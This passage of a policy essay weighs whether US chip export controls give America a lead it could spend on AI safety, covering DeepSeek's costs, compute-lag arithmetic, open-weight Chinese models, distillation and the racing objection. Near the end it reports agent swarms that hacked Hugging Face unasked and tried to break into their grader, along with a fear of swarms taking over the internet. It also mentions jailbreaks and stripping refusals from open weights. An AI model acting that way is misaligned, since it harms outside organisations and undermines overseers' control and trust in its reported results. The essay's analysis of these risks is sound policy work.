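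One of the savings is clearly connected to the export controls. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800 chips, which had slow links between them because of the American rules of 2022. DeepSeek arranged the work so that the chips exchange data while they calculate and rarely have to wait. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who sees such methods as strong evidence that DeepSeek really used H800s, because the methods suit chips with slow links so well. Amodei denies that the controls were the main reason DeepSeek innovated. He may be right about the company as a whole, but his claim is hard to believe for this method.

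DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. The main training run, on 14.8 trillion tokens, took less than two months and used 2.664 million chip-hours. Extending the model to long texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and the final tuning took 5,000. The total was 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

DeepSeek itself points out that this figure leaves out its earlier research and its trial runs on architecture, algorithms and data. The figure also doesn't show what the company spent on chips. CSIS cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers and owned about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. If that estimate is right, the figure is about a third of one per cent of their spending on servers. It is a fair measure of one efficient training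 run, but a newcomer would need far more than $6 million to repeat DeepSeek's success.

Those 50,000 chips also make V3 a poor test of whether a developer can do without chips. Amodei guessed that the big American AI companies had only two or three times as many. DeepSeek could legally buy H800s for about a year, although former officials told CSIS that people in the US government knew by December 2022 that such sales would defeat the policy's purpose.

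### Amodei's arithmetic

Amodei agrees with the engineer that V3 was no miracle, but he concludes that the controls matter as much as before. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling to about a quarter each year. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o were more than half a year older than V3, so by late 2024 one would expect somebody to match them for a third or a quarter of the cost.

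V3 did not quite match the American models. Amodei estimated that it performed like a model trained with half the compute, and he thought this was generous to DeepSeek. Combined with the expected fourfold fall in costs, that twofold gap means V3 would have been on trend if it cost an eighth as much as the American models. Amodei says that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, so V3 beat the trend only if Sonnet cost more than that. Amodei judged V3 to be "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

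Whether V3 was on trend depends heavily on the fourfold rate. A 2020 paper by Amodei's own team suggested a factor of 1.68 a year for better algorithms alone, and CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 3. At 3 a year, V3 would have been on trend at a sixth of the American cost, which means Sonnet would have cost about $33 million. At 1.68, that figure falls to about $19 million, and V3 would look like a real jump. Amodei won't give Sonnet's exact cost, so nobody outside Anthropic can check. CSIS takes the middle position that the overall gain was in line with long-standing trends but some of DeepSeek's techniques were new.

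Who can use the techniques matters more for the American lead. DeepSeek published them. By early 2025, researchers at American universities had reproduced some of its results, and American companies were adapting its methods. Amodei expected developers in both countries to use them.

An efficiency improvement that everyone can use does not change the lead. In the round numbers from his essay, each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points on a set of coding tasks, so an improvement equivalent to doubling compute adds about 6 points to any model's score. A model that scored 40% rises to 46% and one that scored 60% rises to 66%, which leaves the gap at 20 points.

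Anthropic's stronger claim, that an advantage in chips compounds, holds only if the leader finds improvements faster than they reach the follower. Staying ahead in this way would be harder if knowledge spread as easily as the engineer says.

### If knowledge spreads and chips do not

The engineer says that every advance in AI rests on published research, open code and shared engineering practice. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of training on ChatGPT's outputs, but he replies that DeepSeek could have reached the level of R1-Zero, an early version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning, without OpenAI's data.

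Amodei would not necessarily disagree about that moment. The reinforcement stage was so new that raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and several companies could afford that. He expected this to end quickly as spending on the stage rose to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. But Anthropic itself estimated in May 2026 that Chinese models were still only months behind, so competitors have not fallen behind as fast as he suggested. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, rented data centres and copying from American models.

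The spread of knowledge does not obviously help the country with fewer chips, since its rival learns the same methods. Better methods would close the gap only if Chinese developers had some that the Americans lacked, or if extra compute stopped helping. Liang does not expect extra compute to stop helping. In a leaked talk to investors in 2026, he said he saw no ceiling to the scaling of language models.

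The engineer's view also has supporters in the West. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that policies built around hardware no longer suit AI, because developers can improve models through better algorithms and design. It cites DeepSeek's memory savings and use of synthetic data. The article accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing resources, but it does not consider that American companies can apply the same savings to a larger stock of chips.

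### How a compute gap turns into months

The engineer concedes that the controls make top chips harder to get and may delay some breakthroughs. But he says capital markets, supply chains and China's alternative hardware will make it impossible to seal the country off in the long run. He compares AI to energy or cloud computing, where countries compete over infrastructure, rather than to nuclear weapons.

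The engineer's point comes close to conceding the second premise. Amodei's safety argument requires a lead of perhaps two years, and a policy that only changes the pace could provide that. The point is a stronger objection to the January essay, in which Amodei hoped that a temporary lead might become a lasting one. But the engineer never says how long the delay would be, and the buy-time argument depends on it.

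A rough calculation helps. Suppose that the follower has 11 times less compute than the leader, the ratio that Anthropic cites. Suppose also that methods improve fourfold a year, or double in efficiency every six months. With each doubling, the follower can do what used to take twice as many chips. It needs about three and a half doublings to make up a factor of 11, which takes 21 months. (The exact figure is log 11 divided by log 4, or 1.73 years.)

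After 21 months, then, better methods let the follower build the model that the leader can build today. But the leader has benefited from the same improvements, so it is still 11 times ahead and the follower is still 21 months behind.

The example assumes that both countries learn of every improvement at once, that each puts the same share of its compute into its best model, and that a model's ability depends only on compute and methods. It also assumes that neither country gets any more chips, which is plainly false. Epoch AI estimates, according to CSIS, that the compute behind AI has been growing 4.6-fold a year. If it grows at that rate in both countries, the ratio stays at 11, but the follower's effective compute rises about 18-fold a year and reaches the leader's present level in only 10 months.

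The follower's methods may also be better or worse than the leader's. Liang estimated in July 2024 that China needed four times as much compute as the best foreign developers, with a factor of two due to its model designs and training and another factor of two due to its less efficient use of data. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Follower's lag |
|---|---|
| 11 times less compute, methods improve fourfold a year | 21 months |
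| Compute also grows 4.6-fold a year in both countries | 10 months |
| The follower alone has a twofold compute multiplier | 15 months |
| The follower needs four times the compute for the same result | 33 months |

If only the follower has a twofold efficiency multiplier, it cuts the leader's lead by six months, which is as long as Amodei wanted to spend on safety. But the follower keeps that gain only until the leader has the same multiplier, and DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American labs can use them. The 10-month case is a bigger problem for the buy-time argument, because a given advantage in chips provides fewer months of lead when the whole field moves faster, and Amodei expects it to move very fast in the years he cares about.

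### Lags measured in 2026

In 2026, researchers measured shorter lags than nearly all of these. Epoch AI put open-weight models about 4 months behind the best models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. Early in 2025, Amodei had compared V3 to American models 7 to 10 months older. These estimates come from different methods, so they don't establish that the gap has shrunk, but they also don't suggest that the lead is growing towards two years.

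Epoch AI's figure compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. It could overstate China's lag, because according to Anthropic, Chinese companies now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. It could also understate the lag, because American companies hold strong models back from the public, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Public tests may also make trailing developers look closer than they are, since a developer can tune its models to a test it already knows. V3 came close to American models on some important tasks, but Anthropic found Sonnet much better at real-world coding.

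The British figure is useful because it covers a skill that matters for safety. A model that is good at breaking into computers is dangerous whatever else it can do. But the lag on cyber tasks may differ from the lag in, for example, AI research, the skill that would matter most if AI systems began to build their successors.

Anthropic cites a finding by the US Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), that a 2025 version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, compared with 8% for American models. This compares the two countries directly, but it measures safeguards. Nobody can convert it into months, because a Chinese model could be four months behind in ability and have much weaker safeguards.

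The calculation above can also be run backwards, to estimate the compute gap from the lag. If methods improve fourfold a year and no new chips are added, a lag of 4 to 7 months implies that the leader has only about 1.6 to 2.2 times as much compute as the follower. If compute is growing as well, the factor is roughly 2.6 to 5.5. Both ranges are well below 11. The factor of 11 assumes tighter rules than those in force, which explains some of the difference, but Chinese laboratory heads describe a gap already about that large.

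### What Chinese laboratory heads say about compute

On 10 January 2026, several leading Chinese developers spoke at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit hosted by Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, warned against thinking that Chinese models had overtaken American ones. He said that "our gap might still be widening" because most American models are closed and China's successes are among open ones (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*). Zhipu had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, so Tang had little to gain from telling a Beijing audience this.

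Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American compute might exceed China's by 10 to 100 times. He added that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into research on the next generation, while Alibaba used most of its own "just fulfilling delivery requirements". The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that he gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years.

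Lin's account supports Anthropic's claim that an advantage in chips compounds, since a laboratory that uses nearly all its compute to serve customers has little left for experiments. But Lin also thought that rich laboratories waste chips on models that prove useless, while poor ones have to design their algorithms and infrastructure together. Tang went further and called brute-force scaling the dumbest way to raise the limits of intelligence, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. He wanted to judge research by how much intelligence it gains for the resources it uses, but he described this as a hope for 2026, not as something Chinese companies had already achieved.

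Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, gave what may be the best explanation of why China's lag stays short but doesn't close. Once somebody has shown that a method works, he said, Chinese teams can reproduce it within months and with few chips, but China may lack enough people willing to bet on unproven methods. Asked who was most likely to lead the next big change in method, he named OpenAI. But he also listed China's lack of advanced chipmaking machines among its main bottlenecks.

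Liang has been less consistent. In 2024 he blamed the bans on advanced chips for DeepSeek's difficulties. According to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, a selection from a leaked recording that Liang has not confirmed, he told investors in 2026 that the gap with the Americans lies mainly in high-quality data labelled by people, and that neither money nor chips determines how fast it closes. He said that American companies had started earlier and that China could largely solve the problem within a year. But he also complained that labelling is too expensive for DeepSeek to match American spending, which suggests that money does affect the pace.

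Liang also told the investors that exploratory research takes ideas and very few chips. DeepSeek's method for compressing memory partly supports this, since it began with one young researcher's idea, though a team then needed months to make it work. Liang thought China wasted resources because far too many companies were building large models, while the United States had perhaps three. If so, a typical Chinese developer is further behind in compute than China as a whole, and mergers could shorten the lag without more chips.

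These men were talking about their own work, and none of their remarks concerns safety. They all want more compute, so they have some reason to exaggerate the shortage. But they are well placed to know how much chips matter, so their testimony still counts against the claim that efficiency has made chips unimportant.

### Distillation and borrowed chips

A short lag would be strong evidence for the engineer's view if Chinese developers had kept up using only their own methods and the chips that American law allows them. They probably also had outside help with the methods and used chips that the law denies them.

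Some of the help was hardware. Anthropic cites US government and press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips, and a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on such chips in Southeast Asia. *The DeepSeek Thesis*, ChinaTalk's analysis of the leaked minutes, reports that Liang said the bigger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

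The other kind of help is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This is much cheaper than training one from scratch, because the stronger model's developer has already paid for the experiments and labelled data behind those answers. The technique itself is legitimate. DeepSeek, for example, improved V3's reasoning by distilling one of its own R1 models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, which Anthropic says Chinese laboratories do on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

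Distillation makes it very hard to tell why the lag is short. Chinese methods may be so good that the shortage of chips hardly matters, in which case the controls have achieved little. Or perhaps the shortage hurts Chinese developers a great deal, but they hide the damage by learning from American models. Either explanation fits a lag of four months, but in the second case distillation alone would never put a Chinese model in front.

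The engineer's claim about R1-Zero is plausible, since reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers does not need a teacher model. But it concerns a single model, trained when that kind of training was cheap, and doesn't explain how Chinese developers kept up in 2026. Amodei deliberately took no position on distillation in his essay. By May 2026 Anthropic was treating it as a main reason Chinese models were so close to American ones, and quoted a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut that spares companies from building their own supply of training data. Liang's remark that Chinese companies had worked seriously on labelled data for only about half a year fits this account. But Anthropic is a party to the dispute and does not estimate how many months distillation is worth.

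Evidence of copying is also hard to interpret. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese engineers discussing the accusation cited a Chinese Academy of Sciences study that found high levels of distillation in most leading models, open and closed, apart from Claude and Gemini. If distillation is that common, signs of it in a Chinese model do not show that the model owes its position to copying.

If distillation does explain most of the short lag, chip controls alone cannot produce the lead that Amodei wants, and Washington would also have to limit who can query American models, and how much. Anthropic asks for both measures and argues that fewer chips would also make distillation harder. Changing one thing at a time would do more to settle the argument. If American companies stopped distillation while China's chip supply stayed the same, and Chinese models were still only four months behind a year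 later, the engineer would have a strong case.

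## Open-weight models as an answer to chip denial

Chinese developers release many of their strongest models for free. Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, and American chip law does not cover them. This supports a second reply to the premise of a lasting American lead. If a model only a few months behind the best is free to everyone, the United States cannot keep advanced AI to itself, however few chips China gets.

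### Who presents open release as an answer

The legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei made this argument in a Chinese university journal in June 2026. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) translates part of it. Zhang and Xu observe that uploading weights to a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face counts as publishing them under American law, so Chinese models can spread worldwide and become a "source of technological spillover" that American regulators find hard to block. Zhang and Xu write about American regulation in general, but their point also bears on Amodei's argument, because the lead he argues for is less useful if the follower gives its models to everyone.

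On 18 June 2025, Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences described a Chinese path in the magazine *People's Tribune*, in which the country would secure its technological autonomy and draw on innovation from around the world through the open-source community. The link between his remark and the chip bans comes from Cheung and Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, who call open weights a hedge against the bans.

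Chinese leaders praise openness in broader terms. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026), a China scholar at Stanford, notes that Xi turned next to security and control. Webster also traces the phrase "open source and openness" to a Chinese AI plan of 2017, five years before the chip controls, so it cannot have begun as a reply to them. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the Commerce Ministry again promised to encourage open-source development on 16 October 2026, while proposing export limits of its own.

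### How weights get round the chip rules

A company with a closed model runs it in data centres it owns or rents, and customers use it through a website, an app or an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. If the company publishes the weights instead, it still needs chips to train the model, but users can supply the chips to run it. A bank in Lagos could run Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on Nvidia chips that Moonshot could not legally buy.

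A Nigerian bank running a large open-weight model itself would need many AI chips. Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, which fill over 2,000 gigabytes even at 8 bits each, far more than one AI chip can hold in memory. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Smaller customers can pay a cloud company to run the model for them. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, offers its models through American providers such as Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. American data centres then do the inference for a Chinese model. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres counts computing power that goes to companies with Chinese parents, so it does not seem to cover a Nigerian bank or an American cloud company that runs downloaded weights for its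 own customers.

The abandoned US AI Diffusion Rule would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but not for weights that a developer had already published. In 2026, Lawfare reports, the Trump administration was weighing whether to put Moonshot on the Entity List and make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models. By mid-October, the US government had not listed any Chinese open-weight company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Such measures could reduce Moonshot's American business, but they could not delete copies of its models that people elsewhere already have.

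Open weights may also help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which can tune their hardware and software directly to a published model. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that domestic products were "rapidly dismantling" Nvidia's software advantage. He also said it took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's and that production capacity was still a constraint, so better software would not make up for the missing chips.

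### Why developers give models away

Chinese companies have their own reasons for releasing open models. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said in a November 2025 interview that the company's flagship model had been closed in 2024. Zhipu's leaders then saw from DeepSeek's R1 that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from its API. He added that Zhipu had to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". Customers who will not send data to a Chinese company may be willing to run the same model on their own machines. Baidu had also favoured closed models but began releasing weights, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

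Webster adds that attention helps start-ups find investors and talent, and that a company short of chips struggles to serve users while it trains its next model. The controls encourage openness in this case, but only because the company cannot serve everyone itself. It would presumably take the chips if it could get them. Alibaba has a large cloud business, with more machines for serving users and other services to sell them. It has repeatedly kept its best models closed, and ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed too. This suggests that commercial circumstances explain much of Chinese openness, though officials who want Chinese technology to spread have good reason to welcome that openness.

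Releasing open-weight models costs developers some income. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from an Indian think tank, observes that most American companies charge for inference to help pay for training. Chinese developers who give up some of that income already have less to spend. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts invested less than $40 billion.

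### How widely people use Chinese models

By March 2026 developers had built more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. That made Qwen the largest such family on Hugging Face. Singapore's national AI programme used Qwen for one of its recent models. Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads for the first time in 2025, and Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has put the Chinese share of all downloads there at 41%, according to *The Open Weight Advantage*.

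These figures show that Chinese models lead among downloadable models. They exclude use of ChatGPT and Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their best models. Downloads are also free, and a downloaded model may never be used. Anthropic, which sells a closed model, says that businesses still adopt Chinese open models less than closed frontier ones. But the reply depends only on Chinese models being widely available, and the download figures are good evidence that they are.

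### What free weights do not supply

Users can adapt an open-weight model to a language or a profession, but building a much stronger general model usually requires another large training run, and free weights do not provide the chips for one. The largest Chinese runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations by October 2026, according to Epoch AI estimates in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). This is a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold that several past and present American rules have used for very large models. Openness has therefore not freed Chinese laboratories from the shortage of chips for training stronger models, which is where the shortage matters most for the American lead.

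Outside developers send some improvements back, and Luong describes a loop in which wide use produces better versions, which attract more users. But American companies can download these versions too, while Chinese companies cannot inspect the weights of the best American models.

The commission's paper also describes a loop that depends less on large training runs. Open models need less compute to deploy, so Chinese factories can use them widely and collect industrial data that foreigners lack. In a passage quoted in *China’s use of open‑source AI threatens the US lead in AI development* (2026), the paper argues that chip controls are poorly suited to stopping this. If the paper is right, China could lead in factory automation while still trailing in general models. Amodei's argument is about the most capable general systems, and it is much less clear that production-line data would help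 build those.

Open release therefore does little to close the gap between the best American and Chinese models. It has more effect on how the United States can use its lead. Anthropic limited access to Mythos in April 2026 so that trusted organisations could repair their software before others could use such a model to attack it. Suppose the repairs take six months and a Chinese developer matches the model after four. The developer can turn away suspicious customers during the remaining two months if its model is closed, but if the model is open, attackers everywhere can use it before the repairs are finished.

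In this example, Zhang and Xu are right that a lead does not keep a capability contained for long, but the delay before the open model arrives still depends partly on the chips available in China. Someone worried about misuse could accept their whole argument about weights and still conclude that the controls should be tighter, because a longer delay leaves more time for repairs.

### The turn towards closed models

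Some Chinese laboratories have released the weights of their best models since May 2026, when Anthropic noticed a trend toward keeping such models private. Moonshot uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, and Z.AI released those of GLM-5.3 in August. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen 3 Max and the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 private, but then published those of Qwen 3.8 Max and sought a share of the revenue from outside companies that ran it.

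On 16 November 2026 Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights. Developers can use it through Alibaba's own apps or through an API, at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba promised smaller versions of the series soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Because Qwen is the world's most downloaded family of open models, withholding these weights reduces the supply of freely available models more than a similar decision by a smaller company would.

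Money is one likely reason. Chinese media reported a disagreement inside Alibaba in January 2026, with the technical team wanting to release weights in full and management caring more about API revenue. Alibaba also emphasized safety at the launch, saying it had removed training data that would make the model better at cyberattacks, kept data for defensive work, and added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

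Chinese law may also have influenced Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed. The draft rule of 16 October 2026 would require export licences for the weights and core technology of a model that passes any of three thresholds: 10²⁶ calculations in training, 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. Selling access through an API would not count as an export. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, so Alibaba may have wanted to avoid dealing with licensing. But the ministry also promised automatic licences for open-source releases and excluded technology that is already public, so the rule alone hardly explains the decision.

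The proposal was still a draft on 17 November, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an article by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Companies already had to register exports of the listed technologies. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply of open weights, though it was not doing so. If it did, foreign companies would keep the weights they had but get no newer ones. Open Chinese models can make it hard for Washington to contain a capability only as long as Beijing and the companies are willing to keep releasing them.

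### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio in Paris

Some Chinese commentators argue that openness is the safer way to build AI. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, made this argument on 10 February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, was on the same panel.

In her own account, *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together*, Fu (2025) writes that Chinese academics and companies accept that open source has risks but believe it helps people find and fix safety faults in time. They worry more about the complete opacity of some large companies' models. In Paris, she complained about American efforts to block China's technological progress, but she defended openness on safety grounds, not as a way around chip controls.

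Bengio disagreed, saying that open source let criminals misuse the technology, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. But he conceded that "from a safety point of view" it was easier to spot problems with DeepSeek's assistant than with ChatGPT. Fu's account records the same concession.

Her argument is familiar from open-source software, where anyone can read the code, notice a mistake and suggest a repair. It applies less directly to AI models, because nobody can read parameters like code and most Chinese developers keep their training data and training code private. But outsiders who have the weights can run as many tests as they like, examine the model's internal computations, and retrain it to see what changes, while researchers who study a closed model get only the access its owner allows. This supports Fu's argument about finding faults.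 Fixing them is harder, because a developer can publish a corrected model but cannot make anyone stop using the old one.

### Safeguards that users can remove

After building a model, developers usually train it to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who has the weights can weaken or remove those refusals by training the model on examples in which it complies, which takes far less compute than building it did. Anthropic warns that any government or private group could then use an open model for the cyber or biological attacks that its safeguards were meant to prevent. The owner of a closed model can also watch for suspicious accounts, block them or withdraw the model, but a developer who has published the weights has no such control over the copies and cannot see where they have gone.

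In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). This is some evidence that attackers misuse open models, but it does not show how much harm they could have done without them.

Many Chinese experts share the critics' worry. At a May 2026 roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised the problem that released weights cannot be retrieved, and Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a graded system. Developers would only have to file paperwork for basic models, but frontier models would face security assessments and export controls, and core national-security technology would normally stay closed. Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, wants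 to ban the release of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said in November that the cyber abilities of models, and soon their biological ones, would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm".

A senior engineer at Zhipu disagreed in an interview with Cheung and Wang. The engineer argued that few people have enough compute to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the one actor that has enough, the United States, already has better models. That is a fair point about threats to the Chinese state, but a criminal group can do serious damage with much less compute.

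Chinese companies have started to remove some dangerous abilities from their models before release. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This should last longer than training a model to refuse, since an attacker would have to teach the model the missing skill rather than persuade it to use one it already has. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, called the method a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect". One difficulty is that finding a software flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

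Fu was concerned about faults that a secretive company hides or misses, while Bengio was concerned about people who set out to do harm. The same open model can be easier to inspect and easier to abuse. Other Chinese commentators worry about dependence on foreign companies. Zhang and Xu point out that the provider of a foreign closed model can cut off service at any time, and that using the model sends data abroad. A ministry or bank that has a model's weights can run it offline. Webster notes that Mandarin generally has one word for safety and security, so a Chinese official can call open weights safe because they reduce dependence on foreign companies, without having misuse or alignment in mind.

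Misalignment is the risk that matters most to the buy-time argument. Openness lets more researchers study how a model goes wrong, but if a released model proved dangerously misaligned, nobody could withdraw every copy. Several Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans would probably meet such dangers first because they are ahead. He suggests Chinese officials may expect this to give them time to block a release or require specific safeguards. Beijing would then rely on an American lead to buy time for its own safety decisions, and it would need American companies to disclose what had gone wrong before the next Chinese weights were released.

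## Whether the time gained is spent on safety or on racing

Even if chip controls keep American models a year ahead of Chinese ones, they buy time for AI safety only if someone in the United States gives up part of that lead to work on safety. Critics reply that a country that sees AI as a race will use its lead to get further ahead.

### The racing objection

Put as premises, the objection runs as follows.

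1. A lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives some of it up.
2. American policy treats AI as a contest to be won.
3. A country that wants to win will not give up its lead.

It follows that the lead will not make AI safer.

Chinese commentators usually offer only parts of this argument. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, a safety-minded scholar who takes part in talks with American experts, comes closest to the second premise. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, writes that the language of "winning the AI race" now dominates many policy discussions in Washington. She warns that if governments read every advance in AI as a gain for one side, cooperation on safety becomes politically difficult when they most need it. She worries that the two countries will stop working together against cyberattacks and biological risks, but she doesn't say that the United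 States will waste its lead.

State media raised the question of American restraint more directly. In a post shortly before planned talks on AI, CCTV asked for outside audits of companies such as Anthropic and said that if Washington wants to discuss rules, it must first prove that they are "equally effective against its own companies". *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes the post. In September, Chen Yixin, a top Chinese security official, accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

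The third premise is the weakest. A government that wants to win can still spend time on safety if its lead is large enough or something frightens it.

### Winning as a reason not to slow down

The US government often describes AI as a race to be won. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. American companies had encouraged this language for years, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen argued against AI safety regulation by warning of a Chinese victory.

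American officials cite China as a reason not to slow down, which matters more than slogans, since slogans prove little by themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Six days later Trump called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, as The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports.

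This is awkward for the buy-time argument, which predicts that a government with a comfortable lead will feel free to be careful. The United States was ahead in September 2026, yet its president and treasury secretary still said that it could not risk slowing down. Defenders of the argument can answer that a lead of less than a year isn't comfortable and that tighter controls would produce a longer one. But then they need to say how long a lead would change Trump's mind, and there is no obvious answer if every month of lead is worth keeping, as the military argument for chip controls implies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing one that is three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen.

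In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out voluntary safeguards for increasingly dangerous models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

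This is strong evidence for the racing objection. Anthropic, one of the companies most identified with safety, promised to stop if it had to, then withdrew the promise because competitors might not stop. But its new condition, that it will pause only with a significant lead, also fits the buy-time argument, since a longer lead should make it more willing to pause. However, the competitor may be OpenAI, and keeping chips from China does not lengthen Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

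In a footnote to the June essay, Amodei gives a general reason to distrust rigid commitments. He says that with a fixed list of requirements, the ones that hardly matter are likely to take up 95% of a company's compliance work, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. That is a fair argument for flexible rules, but it doesn't explain why a decision to pause should depend on how far behind the competition is.

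### The summer pauses and the letter

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their internal models had hacked other organisations. In the most serious case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had asked them to. They also tried to break into the program that graded their performance.

Both companies then paused training on new models and largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The think tank links the pauses to the incidents and does not say that a lead over China made them possible. A company whose models have just broken into someone else's computers has good reason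 to stop for two weeks even if it has no lead over its rivals.

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI could develop faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They urged the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" but did not say how. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. By early September neither had begun a formal slowdown, and Anthropic said it wanted the industry to adopt a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate one.

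The US government had also restrained its own companies, despite its talk of winning. The Center for American Progress describes what was in effect a secret licensing system, which Washington had created over the previous few months. Officials used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The system exempted Chinese open-weight models. Washington had therefore already partly met CCTV's demand that American rules bind American companies, though the secrecy made this hard for anyone in Beijing to check. The think tank says that the administration was "mugged by reality", which again suggests that danger prompted the restraint.

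### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to make models more capable at a slower rate. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI systems had been speeding up the development of their successors since roughly that summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

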